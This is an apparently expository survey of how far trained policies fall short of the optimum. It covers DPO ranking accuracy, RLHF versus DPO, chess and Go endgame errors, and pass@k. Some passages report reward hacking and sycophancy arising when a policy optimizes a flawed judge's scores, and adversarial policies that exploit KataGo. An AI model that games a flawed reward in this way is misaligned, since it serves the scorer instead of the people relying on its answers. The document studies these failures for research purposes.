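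Brantley and colleagues' guarantee therefore assumes a minimum success rate for the reference policy. If that minimum falls tenfold, the number of draws must rise about a hundredfold to keep the relevant part of their error bound the same. They consider the assumption reasonable because they don't expect training to solve problems that the reference fails in all 50 attempts. When they dropped every problem with no right answer in eight draws, training took 28% less time and accuracy rose slightly. But the policy may fall furthest short of the optimum on those problems, so they matter for measuring the gap. The work on diversity collapse described earlier found that training can enable a model to solve some problems it had failed 256 times.

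Rewards on a continuous scale, such as reward-model scores, cause a similar difficulty. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates the sampling noise when the reference's rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The variance of e^(r/β), divided by its squared mean, is e^(σ²/β²) − 1. Estimating log Z to within about 0.1 therefore takes roughly 170 draws when σ = β, but about 810,000 when σ = 3β. In the second case, the optimum's average reward is three standard deviations above the reference's, a level that only one in 740 reference answers exceeds.

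Quantile reward policy optimization avoids this problem by replacing each answer's score with the fraction of reference answers that score lower. If there are no ties, these fractions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Z is always β(e^(1/β) − 1). The optimal value is then known exactly for the objective with the new reward, but not for the original objective.

Rare answers matter even more when their reward is wrong. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies a judge that overrates bad answers. Suppose the reference gives bad answers 0.1% of the time, and their true reward is −1 but the judge gives them +1. Good answers have a true reward of 0, and the judge also gives them 0. The judge's mean squared error over the reference's answers is only 0.004, yet with β = 0.1 the optimal policy for the judge's reward gives a bad answer 95.7% of the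 time.

Experts labeling the reference model's answers would rarely see the ones the judge gets wrong. Dandapanthula and colleagues instead choose answers for labeling from a distribution that covers the policies training might produce. In their simplified model, this reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of roughly one over the probability of a bad answer, or about 1,000 here. In experiments on clinical notes and sycophancy, correcting the judge with these labels reduced reward hacking, while labels on the reference model's answers did not. Their theory assumes that the true reward is close to the judge's, which developers usually can't verify.

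### How far DPO models fell short in 2024

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, avoided estimating Z by comparing answers in pairs. Z cancels when we divide one answer's optimal probability by another's. If a fraction a of raters prefers answer A to answer B, and preferences follow the standard formula, then

π*(A) / π*(B) = ref(A) / ref(B) × (a / (1 − a))^(1/β)

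A model's ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the preferred answer at least as much probability as the other. Idealized ranking accuracy is the share that the optimum would rank correctly, according to this formula. Suppose the reference model makes the rejected answer 10 times as likely as the preferred one, and 75% of raters agree on the preference. With β = 0.1, the optimum multiplies the preferred answer's odds by 3^10, or 59,049, which reverses the ranking. With β = 0.5, it multiplies them by only 9, so the optimum still ranks the pair wrongly.

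Chen and colleagues tested four open chat models on comparisons from the AlpacaFarm dataset. They calculated the idealized figure for a range of β values and reported the median. They also reported a version normalized for length, since longer answers have lower probabilities.

| Model | Accuracy | Idealized | Accuracy, length-normalized | Idealized, length-normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
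| Tülu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The shortfalls range from 19 percentage points, for Gemma with length normalization, to 59 points, for Llama without it. Weak optimization is probably not the only cause, and some of the shortfall may reflect limited data. The idealized policy is the exact optimum for these same pairs, given the share of raters who preferred each answer. Developers train on other comparisons, often with a single label for each.

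In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, then checked how the models ranked the training pairs. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly when held-out loss was lowest. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

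This follows from the DPO loss, which for each pair is −log σ(βm), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) and m is the increase, in nats, in the log odds of the preferred answer since the start of training. Every pair starts with m = 0 and a loss of 0.693, whether or not the reference ranks it correctly. If the reference favors the wrong answer by c nats, m has to reach c before the ranking reverses, so the loss must fall to −log σ(βc). With β = 0.1 and c = 10, this is 0.31. With c = 50, which is plausible for long answers, it is 0.007. Training can therefore reduce the loss a great deal by widening the margin on pairs that were already ranked correctly and weakening the preference for the wrong answer on the others. For example, moving a pair from 100 to 1 against the preferred answer to 10 to 1 against it lowers the loss, even though the model still favors the wrong answer.

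There appears to be no direct replication on newer models, so the 19-to-59-point range describes 7-billion-parameter models from 2023 and early 2024. Some later methods work around the difficulty. *FocalPO* (2025), for example, concentrates training on pairs the model already ranks correctly.

### When perfect training still misses the optimum

DPO's derivation assumes that the network can represent any policy, which is surely false of real networks. Every policy implies a reward, β log(π/ref). *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO picks the policy whose implied reward best fits the true preferences, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data. If the network can't represent the true reward, the result depends on which comparisons the developers collected.

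The example has three answers, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with a single adjustable number θ. The answers' probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1, and the reference has θ = 0. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first answer and the third. Raters tend to prefer the first, so DPO raises θ, which also lowers the probability of the second answer, which is the best. If β = 10 and the data contain no other comparisons, θ settles at 0.1 and the average reward falls from 2 to about 1.97. More data wouldn't help, because the example assumes unlimited comparisons that follow the standard formula exactly. Training against an accurate reward model would lower θ and raise the average reward.

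The analysis applies when β is large enough to keep the policy very close to the reference, but developers commonly use much smaller values. Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix, AuxDPO, which adds extra variables to the loss so that the network's limits distort the fit less. In their language-model tests, it consistently beat DPO on held-out human preferences.

Training with a separate reward model, usually called RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), has the opposite weakness. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares RLHF with DPO, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimization, and scoring each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

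| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network can represent the optimum | Both reach the optimum | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy network cannot | RLHF is at least as good | Either can be better |

If the policy network and the reward model are both inadequate but have equivalent limitations, RLHF and DPO perform equally well, and a version of DPO that collects fresh comparisons during training can beat both. But with a good reward model and an inadequate policy network, Shi and colleagues found cases in which this version did worse than RLHF, even with a specially designed method for choosing the pairs.

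It is hard to tell which case applies to a given chatbot. InstructGPT paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy, so the reward model may well have been the weaker part. When the policy network can't represent the optimum, even perfect training leaves a gap equal to β times the KL divergence of the network's best possible policy from the optimum.

With limited data, DPO can be less accurate than reward modeling. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the reward depends on only k of d possible features. DPO's estimation error is at least on the order of d/n, where n is the number of comparisons, while a reward model that exploits the sparsity can reduce its error to about (k log d)/n. With 1,000 features of which 5 matter, these rates are 1,000/n and 35/n, ignoring constants. Both networks can represent the right answer here, so DPO's disadvantage comes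 entirely from needing more data.

All these comparisons assume that one reward describes everyone's preferences. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) considers users with different preferences and takes their average reward as the target. DPO can then rank answers differently from the optimum. In one example with three answers, raising one answer's share of the data from 2% to 4% reversed DPO's ranking of the other two, although no user's preferences had changed.

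### What ranking accuracy says about sampled answers

When a model's ranking accuracy is low, its raw probabilities are a poor guide to which of two given answers people prefer. This matters if developers use those probabilities to choose between answers or to generate further training data. Low ranking accuracy is much weaker evidence about the answers the model writes itself, because the test uses two fixed answers from a dataset, and the model may be extremely unlikely to write either.

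The gap identity weights each answer by how often the policy gives it. A particular 200-token answer might have a probability of around e^−200 under both the trained policy and the optimum, so ranking it wrongly would add practically nothing to the optimality gap. Length also distorts the ranking. At one nat per token, an extra 20 tokens make an answer almost 500 million times less likely, but raters often prefer the longer of two answers. This may be why the four models scored below 50% before length normalization.

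Chen and colleagues tested how ranking accuracy relates to win rate by having GPT-4 compare a Pythia model's answers with a baseline's at several points during DPO training. Early on, ranking accuracy and the win rate, meaning how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers, rose together. Once the model had moved far from its reference, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the loss on held-out comparisons was still improving. The researchers suspect that further widening the gap in probability between the answers in each pair had begun to damage the writing ability the model had before preference training.

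Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, likewise warn that held-out loss is an unreliable signal for when to stop. DPO's theoretical guarantees require data that cover every policy the network could produce, because one poorly covered answer can look better than it is. Their alternative, PEPO, trains several DPO-style policies on separate parts of the data. It then puts the policies' probabilities on a common scale and weights each answer by the lowest one. An answer therefore gains little if only one policy gives it too high a probability. PEPO consistently outperformed DPO on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and also did well on one with 34 billion.

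## Games and simulated tasks whose best play is known

For some games, computers have worked out the best moves exactly, so researchers can count a trained policy's errors against perfect play. They can't do this for a chatbot, because its best possible policy is at most a formula with a term that nobody can estimate well. Some of the optimality gaps found in games are tiny, but researchers have also trained opponents that beat a superhuman Go program in almost every game, even though human amateurs can beat those opponents.

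### Counting errors

In a game with no chance and no hidden information, every position is a win, a draw or a loss for the player to move if both sides play perfectly. A computer can find out which by working backward from finished games. A position is a win if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and a loss if every move leaves the opponent in a won one. A mistake is a move that makes the result worse, for example by turning a win into a draw. Winning slowly is not a mistake if the reward depends only on the result.

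Without an exact solution, even experts can overestimate how well a program plays. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) gives the example of awari, a board game solved in 2002. The top programs, Marvin and Softwari, had a reputation for almost perfect play, but they chose a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time, respectively.

### Chess endings, with and without search

Endgame tablebases give the best moves and the result under perfect play for chess positions with up to seven pieces, counting the kings, though chess as a whole remains unsolved. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) used these tablebases in *On the Road to Perfection?* to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. Both learn by playing against themselves, and their neural networks assign a probability to each possible move and estimate who is winning.

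The test used only positions from nontrivial three- and four-piece endings where a wrong move could change the result. The weak network had been updated only 60 times since starting from random play, while the strong one was the best in its series as of May 2021. Each network played first without search and then with a search of 400 simulations. The table gives the number of mistakes in the four-piece endings.

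| Ending | Positions | Weak network | Weak + search | Strong network | Strong + search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen v. queen | 2,055,004 | 175,623 | 12,740 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Queen v. rook | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 3,750 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Rook v. rook | 2,429,734 | 177,263 | 6,097 | 252 | 0 |
| Pawn v. pawn | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 41,763 | 20,884 | 423 |
| Pawn v. queen | 4,320,585 | 449,807 | 46,981 | 6,132 | 13 |
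| Pawn v. rook | 5,514,997 | 643,187 | 60,605 | 13,227 | 196 |
| All six | 20,633,233 | 2,061,880 | 171,936 | 47,581 | 714 |

The weak network made a mistake in 10% of these positions and the strong one in 0.23%. The strong network with search made one mistake in about 29,000 positions, and none in the three-piece endings. These averages count every position once. Real games reach some positions far more often than others, so the error rate in actual play could be higher or lower.

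The search is a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows the tree until it reaches a new position. At each step it picks the move with the highest value of

Q + C × P × √N_total / (1 + N)

Q is the average estimated result of the simulations that tried this move, P is the network's probability for the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. N_total is the sum of N over all moves in that position, and C is a constant. The second term steers the search toward moves that the network favors and shrinks as the search tries them. The network then evaluates the new position, and the search uses this estimate to update Q for every move along the path.

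A network and the same network with search are therefore different policies, each with its own optimality gap, so an error rate for Leela means little without the search budget. In queen against rook, searching with 400 simulations reduced the strong network's mistakes by a factor of 87. The weak network with search made slightly fewer mistakes in that ending than the strong network alone, but the strong network alone did better in the other five endings.

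Haque and colleagues also sorted the positions by decision depth. For a winning position, this is the number of moves to checkmate, counting both players' moves. For a drawn position, it is the longest that the player could hold out after a losing move. The strong network alone made more mistakes at depths with few positions. This is probably because self-play seldom reaches such positions, so misplaying them adds almost nothing to the training loss and training does little to correct the mistakes. But the researchers did not count how often the training games reached each depth, and rare positions may also be harder. The pattern also holds for draws in queen against rook, which make up only 3.4% of the positions. The network misplayed 2% of these draws, compared with 0.15% of the wins.

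With search, mistakes occurred only at greater depths. More search usually corrected them, but a small search sometimes replaced a good move with a bad one. In one pawn ending, the network slightly favored the winning move but overestimated the position after a drawing move. The search chose the drawing move with any number of simulations up to 1,600. After about 2,200, the tree was deep enough to confirm the win, and from 2,700 on the program played the winning move.

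In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, the same group (Sadmine, Husna and Müller) tested both programs on harder endings with three to five pieces, using a 1% sample of the five-piece positions. They set both programs to a fixed strength below Leela's best, so the results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Without search, Leela misplayed 1.3% of winning positions and 1.1% of drawn ones, while Stockfish misplayed 1.5% and 1.7%. Bishop and knight against a pawn was the hardest ending for both, with error rates between 3% and 8%.

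Some of Stockfish's mistakes would surprise a human player. In queen and rook against a pawn, White was attacking the pawn and could usually just take it in 87% of the positions Stockfish misplayed, compared with 57.5% of those it played correctly. Stockfish misplayed only 0.26% of the winning positions in this ending, so an average would hide these mistakes.

### Go endings against an exact solver

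Go has no tablebases, but some of its endings split into local battles that a program can solve separately and then combine. Husna and Müller used such a solver to test KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. They started with 22 puzzles by the mathematicians Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe, in which White can win by half a point with perfect play. They then added hundreds of easier positions and versions of the puzzles with clearer boundaries.

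KataGo's strong network chose a winning move in 58% of the original puzzles without search, and in 74% with a search of 100 visits (simulations). On 126 positions from perfectly played games, which often have several winning moves, it scored 94% without search and 98% with it. KataGo can therefore seem almost perfect or quite poor depending on which endings the tester picks.

More search did not reliably help. As the search budget rose from 100 visits to 102,400, the strong network's success rate first rose and then fell. In one puzzle with a single winning move, KataGo gave every move less than a 40% chance of winning and eventually ranked a losing one highest. In another, it found a winning move after 1,600 visits but later switched to a losing one. Enough search solved the chess cases, but in these puzzles the network's estimates barely distinguished winning moves from losing ones, even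 deep in the tree.

Husna and Müller also played matches between KataGo and the solver, with KataGo using 500 visits. KataGo kept its win in 90.8% of the matches that started from positions in perfectly played games. A single mistake against a perfect opponent loses the game, so winning requires a run of correct moves. A player that is right 98.3% of the time, for example, has a 90% chance of making six correct moves in a row.

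### Small agents in fully solved games

Computers can solve some games from the first move, rather than only their endings. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained small AlphaZero-style agents on two such games, Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a grid and removing it along with everything below and to the right. Whoever takes the poisoned top-left square loses.

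In Connect Four, 78.5% of the agent's moves matched the solver's, but the agent made at least one mistake in each of its 60 games. On average, the first mistake came around the second move. This test is stricter than the one in chess because the solver ranks faster wins and slower losses higher, so some of the agent's mistakes may only have delayed a win.

In Chomp, a correct move is one that leaves the opponent in a lost position. When a winning move was available, the agent found it 61% of the time on a 9×10 board and 47% of the time on a 10×11 board. In sample games on square boards, it found every winning move. A player can win on a square board by taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned one and then mirroring the opponent's moves, but other rectangular boards have no comparably simple strategy.

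Kong and colleagues then added a term to the training loss that rewarded agreement with the solver, without changing the network or the search. On the 10×11 board, the agent now played all 60 games perfectly. The network was therefore large enough to represent winning play from the opening, and the original agent had played poorly because ordinary self-play failed to find it.

One reason may be that self-play produces some misleading training data. In Connect Four, players in theoretically lost positions still won 14% of the time because their opponents made mistakes, so the network learned to rate such positions as wins. This can't be the whole explanation, because the rate was slightly higher, at 17%, for the agent with solver training, which still played better. The solver also helped less in Connect Four, where the share of matching moves rose only to 85% and no game was perfect.

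Even the agent that played 60 perfect games on the 10×11 board was wrong in 6 of 35 positions that Kong and colleagues reached by random moves. They suggest that the agent had little practice with such positions because perfect play from the opening may never reach them. The samples are small, but whether the agent played optimally clearly depended on which positions it faced.

### Benchmark tasks turned into tables

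Reinforcement learning researchers also use many single-player tasks, such as old Atari games, and usually report scores without knowing the highest possible score. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) calculated it for 155 tasks. The collection, BRIDGE, has 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen benchmark and 33 small grid worlds. For each task, a program tried every action in every state it could reach and recorded the reward and the next state in a table. Some tables have tens of millions of states. Working backward through a table gives the best possible total reward. To keep the tables manageable, the researchers limited tasks to between 10 and 200 steps and removed randomness.

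PPO, which is also used to train language models, reached the exact optimum in 95 of the 155 tasks within 5 million steps. DQN, which learns to predict the total reward that will follow each action, did so in 117. At least one of the two succeeded in 119 tasks, so DQN succeeded within the same limit in 24 of the 60 tasks where PPO failed. These counts don't measure how far the policies fell short of the optimum in the other tasks.

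The tables also helped explain which tasks are easy. Suppose an agent tests each action many times by taking it once and then acting at random until the end. In 104 of the 155 tasks, always choosing the action with the highest average reward in this test is optimal. PPO solved 80 of these 104 tasks, or 77%, but only 15 of the other 51, or 29%.

Suppose a lock has 20 switches, each with two settings, one of them correct. If the reward is 1 only when all 20 are right, random trials reveal almost nothing, and there are more than a million combinations to try. If the reward is the number of correct switches, setting any one switch correctly raises the reward by 1, however the others are set. About 100 trials of each setting, with the other switches set at random, are enough to detect this difference, so a learner can solve the whole lock in about 4,000 trials, even though the reward comes only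 at the end.

The effective horizon puts a number on this difference. Take an algorithm that chooses its actions one at a time. For each choice, it tries every possible sequence of the next k actions, follows each sequence with random actions m times, and takes the first action of the sequence with the best average. With A actions available and T steps in the task, this requires about T² × Aᵏ × m steps in total. The effective horizon is

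H = k + log_A m

with k and m chosen to make H as small as possible while still giving at least a 50% chance of finding the optimum. The total is then T² × A^H, whereas the worst case for any algorithm grows as A^T. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, with three actions, H is at most 10.2. The corresponding bound is about 180 million steps, compared with a worst case of around 10²⁵. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million.

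Across BRIDGE, the rank correlation between this bound and the number of steps PPO needed was 0.81, slightly higher than the 0.77 between PPO's and DQN's results. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 31. In 86% of tasks, the bound also correctly predicted whether PPO would reach the optimum, compared with 61% for guessing that it always would. The 86% is somewhat inflated because Laidlaw and colleagues used the cutoff that worked best on these same tasks.

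The effective horizon also helped predict how much PPO gains from starting with a pretrained policy, which then replaces random play in the definition. Reinforcement learning on language models also starts from a pretrained policy, but calculating the effective horizon requires a full table of the task's states and transitions, which is infeasible for open-ended conversation.

In the original BRIDGE tasks, an agent could succeed by memorizing one sequence of actions. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, prevented this by adding a 25% chance at each step that the previous action would repeat. PPO solved 96 of the 155 modified tasks, DQN solved 76, and SQIRL, the researchers' own algorithm, solved 69. SQIRL explores at random, trains a network to predict the results of random play, and looks at most five steps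 ahead. It solved 85% of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of the tasks that both failed.

PPO's 96 is not quite comparable with the earlier 95. The researchers tuned PPO slightly, and they counted a task as solved once the average reward over 100 test runs reached the optimum. They tested every 10,000 steps, so a slightly suboptimal policy had up to 500 chances to pass by luck. SQIRL's results still support the earlier explanation that reinforcement learning tends to reach the optimum where the results of random play already strongly suggest the best action.

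### Exploitability

In a two-player game, a policy's score depends on its opponent. Exploitability measures the worst case:

exploitability = best score any opponent can get against the policy − value of the game

A policy's exploitability is how much more the strongest opponent scores against it than the value of the game, which is what that opponent would score if both sides played perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the value is 0. Suppose a policy plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Its strongest opponent always plays paper, winning half the games and losing a quarter, for an average of 0.25. The policy's exploitability is therefore 0.25. It breaks even on average against a copy of itself, so its scores in those games would not reveal this weakness.

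Go has around 10¹⁷² possible positions, too many for anyone to calculate the best opponent against a given policy. But any real opponent's results give a lower bound on the policy's exploitability, since the best opponent must do at least as well. If the players alternate colors and a win counts as 1, two perfect players would each average one half. If an opponent wins 97% of its games against a policy, the policy's exploitability is therefore at least 0.47, out of a maximum of 0.5.

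Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found such an opponent for KataGo. They trained an adversary with much the same method used to train KataGo, except that it played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During its search, the adversary could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started from random play and faced early versions of KataGo first, then stronger ones as its win rate rose.

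The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of KataGo's compute. The researchers then blocked this strategy with a simple rule about passing and trained a new adversary, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

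This second adversary was trained with 14% as much compute as KataGo. It won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well beyond the level of the best humans. At 10 million visits per move, which take more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Given the small sample, the adversary's true win rate at that setting was probably between 58% and 84%.

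Human amateurs beat the adversary. But a Go expert on the team learned the ring strategy from its games and, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot online in more than 90% of games. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other people have used ring attacks to beat several other top programs.

### Defenses and their limits

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions where a ring attack was already under way. KataGo soon became almost immune to the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the new version at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions and tested two more defenses.

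One defense alternated nine times between training a new attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighborhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table gives the win rates of newly trained or further trained adversaries. The last column is the lower bound on exploitability, assuming alternating colors and ignoring sampling error.

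| Program under attack | Visits per move | Adversary wins | Exploitability at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% | 0.47 |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10,000,000 | 72% | 0.22 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 0.41 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 0.15 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 0.06 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | 81% | 0.31 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 0 |
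| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 0.28 |

The defenses helped, especially with a lot of search. After nine rounds, the adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won 4% at 4,096, although a different one won 42% at 65,536. An adversary's win rate below one half gives no useful lower bound on how far the program is from perfect play, because even a perfect player could lose every game in which it has the losing color. It also doesn't show that the program is safe, since a better adversary may exist.

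Most of the successful adversaries used variations on the ring attack, which humans can recognize and avoid without much trouble. KataGo learned to handle each variation it trained on, but not the attack in general. The 91% result came from a different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recovering. Finding a new attack also took a lot of compute. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defender.

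### Nearly perfect and highly exploitable

In self-play, a position's weight in training depends on how often it arises. When KataGo plays a copy of itself, the copy also misjudges rings of connected stones, so it doesn't deliberately set up attacks on them. If, for illustration, a fatal ring appeared in one self-play game in 100,000, fixing the weakness would improve KataGo's average result by at most 0.001 percentage points, too little to have much effect on training. An opponent that can force a ring in nearly every game beats KataGo 97% of the time.

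Leela could also be exploitable in chess despite a very low error rate. With search, it made only 46 mistakes in almost 1.6 million positions of queen against rook, but each mistake gave up a win or a draw. An opponent could exploit such mistakes only if it could steer the game to those positions, and the chess tests did not examine whether one can.

In theory, idealized forms of self-play converge to a policy that nobody can exploit. KataGo can be exploited, so its training evidently stopped well short of that policy, though far above human level. Since the vision transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it rather than the type of network. Like Wang and colleagues, they suggest trying methods designed for this problem, such as training against a varied population of opponents, or counterfactual regret minimization, which poker programs have used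 to beat professional players.

A large comparison in other games gives some reason to doubt that the specialized methods work better. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) introduced programs that calculate exploitability exactly for five large games with hidden information. Across more than 7,000 training runs, deep-learning versions of the specialized methods did no better than general-purpose algorithms such as PPO. Go has no hidden information and is much too large for an exact calculation, so the specialized methods might still work better there.

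## The gap between a policy's best attempts and its average

For most reinforcement learning tasks, nobody knows the best possible score, but an agent's own history can show that it is falling short. If the agent averages 300 points in a game but has sometimes scored 900, then 900 was possible, at least in those attempts. It is harder to tell whether the agent could score 900 regularly or was just lucky.

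### The best 5% of experience

*Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Berseth, 2025) turns this idea into an estimator. An episode is one complete run of a task, and its return is the total reward the agent collects. The estimator compares the agent's best training episodes with what its policy now achieves on average:

gap = average return of the best 5% of episodes − average return of the learned policy

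One version picks the best 5% of all episodes since training began. Another uses only recent episodes, which the agent may still be learning from.

Berseth wanted to separate two causes of a low score. A low score with a small gap suggests that the agent never came across good behavior, while a large gap suggests that it did but failed to learn to repeat it.

Because tasks have different scoring systems, Berseth divides the gap by the distance between the initial policy and the best 5%, then averages over tasks:

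normalized gap = (best 5% − learned policy) / (best 5% − initial policy)

A normalized gap of 0 means that the learned policy does as well on average as its best episodes, and 1 means that it is no better than when training started. An agent that starts at 100 points, averages 400 after training and averages 1,000 in its best episodes has a normalized gap of 600/900, or 0.67.

Berseth tested PPO and DQN with four random seeds per experiment. The tasks included Atari games, simplified versions of them called MinAtar, a survival game called Craftax, and getting simulated bodies to walk or run. Berseth claims that overall, the best experience was 2 to 3 times better than the learned policy. On Atari-5, five games that represent the larger Atari benchmark, the normalized gap was about 0.68, so training had covered only about a third of the distance from the initial policy to the best episodes.

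The gap was very small on HalfCheetah, an easy task in which a simulated two-legged body learns to run. It was large on Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game with rare rewards, where the policy's average return stayed near zero even though its best episodes scored much higher. In many tasks, further training did not shrink the gap.

Berseth also added an exploration bonus called RND, which gives the agent extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. Average returns rose, but the best episodes improved more, so the gap widened. Larger networks also widened it. Berseth concludes that agents find more good behavior under these conditions but learn from less of it. The exploration bonus may also widen the gap by making the agent try a wider range of behavior. Its returns then vary more, which alone raises the top 5% relative to the average.

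### How much of the gap could be luck

Suppose a game's score doesn't depend on how it is played, and each episode's return is a random draw from a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 50. Every policy is then optimal. The best 5% of episodes still average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, or about 203 points, which is about twice the policy's average. The normalized gap is 1, its worst value, because training cannot raise the policy's average above its starting point.

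The figure of 2.06 is the height of the standard bell curve at the cutoff for the top 5% (0.103), divided by 0.05. With a cutoff of 1%, it would be 2.67, so the size of the gap also depends on an arbitrary choice of cutoff. For the best episodes to score three times the average, the standard deviation would have to be almost as large as the mean, which is plausible in games where one early mistake can end an episode.

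Berseth acknowledges that the estimate may be too high and checks it on deterministic tasks, where the same actions always have the same results. Replaying the best episode's actions in these tasks earns the same return every time, so the return is attainable and isn't due to luck in the environment. The difference between that return and the policy's average is therefore a lower bound on the true optimality gap. In deterministic MinAtar versions of Space Invaders and Breakout, the replayed episode scored higher than the average of the best 5%, which in turn was higher than the learned policy's average.

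The agent's own randomness can explain part of these gaps. DQN occasionally takes a random action to explore, and in these games one bad move can ruin an episode. When the policy always took the action it rated highest, its score in Breakout came close to the average of the best 5%. Much of the Breakout gap therefore came from exploration, which developers can turn off after training. Replay also shows only that one sequence of actions works from one starting position. The same score may be much harder to reach for a network that has to choose its actions from its observations.

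In tasks with random outcomes, replay does not show how much of the gap between an agent's best and average episodes comes from luck. In HalfCheetah, for example, it gave a poor estimate of the best achievable performance. The 2 to 3 times figure therefore reflects both unlearned skill and luck, in unknown proportions. It could also understate the distance to the true optimum, since even the agent's best episodes may fall far short of it.

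### Pass@k

This kind of luck matters less when a program checks a language model's answers. The same answer to the same problem always earns the same reward, so a model that produces a correct answer once could get the full reward for that problem every time by repeating it.

The standard measure of a model's best attempts is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

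pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A benchmark's pass@k is the average of this over all its problems, and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. As p is unknown, researchers estimate pass@k by drawing n answers, where n is at least k, and counting the number of correct ones, c. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, use an unbiased estimator from earlier work on code generation:

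pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the share of all groups of k answers that contain no correct one. If one of eight answers is correct and k is 4, half the possible groups include it, so the estimate is 50%. Putting p = 1/8 into the first formula gives 41%, and that shortcut is too low on average.

Pass@k can distinguish models with the same accuracy. If one model has a 30% chance of solving each problem, and another has a 60% chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest, both average 30% on a single attempt. As the number of independent attempts per problem grows, the first model's pass@k approaches 100%, while the second's can't exceed 50%.

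| | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% on every problem | 30% | 76% | 99.7% |
| 60% on half, 0% on the rest | 30% | 49% | 50% |

If training could only make existing successes more frequent, the first model could reach 100% accuracy and the second 50%. Both now have 30% accuracy, so the first is 70 points below its reachable optimum and the second is 20 points below.

### How much of the base model's potential training uses

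Yue and colleagues compared the accuracy of trained models with the share of problems that the base model, their reference policy, could solve within 256 attempts. They call the difference the sampling efficiency gap. It closely resembles Berseth's estimator, except that the best attempts come from the model before reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with six reinforcement learning algorithms on 2,000 competition mathematics problems, then tested the trained models on 821 others.

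| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 | Gap to the base model's pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 58.9 points |
| ReMax | 23.8% | 67.5% | 45.3 |
| GRPO | 25.1% | 68.3% | 44.0 |
| DAPO | 26.5% | 67.0% | 42.6 |
| PPO | 26.8% | 69.2% | 42.3 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0% | 69.7% | 41.1 |
| RLOO | 28.1% | 69.2% | 41.0 |

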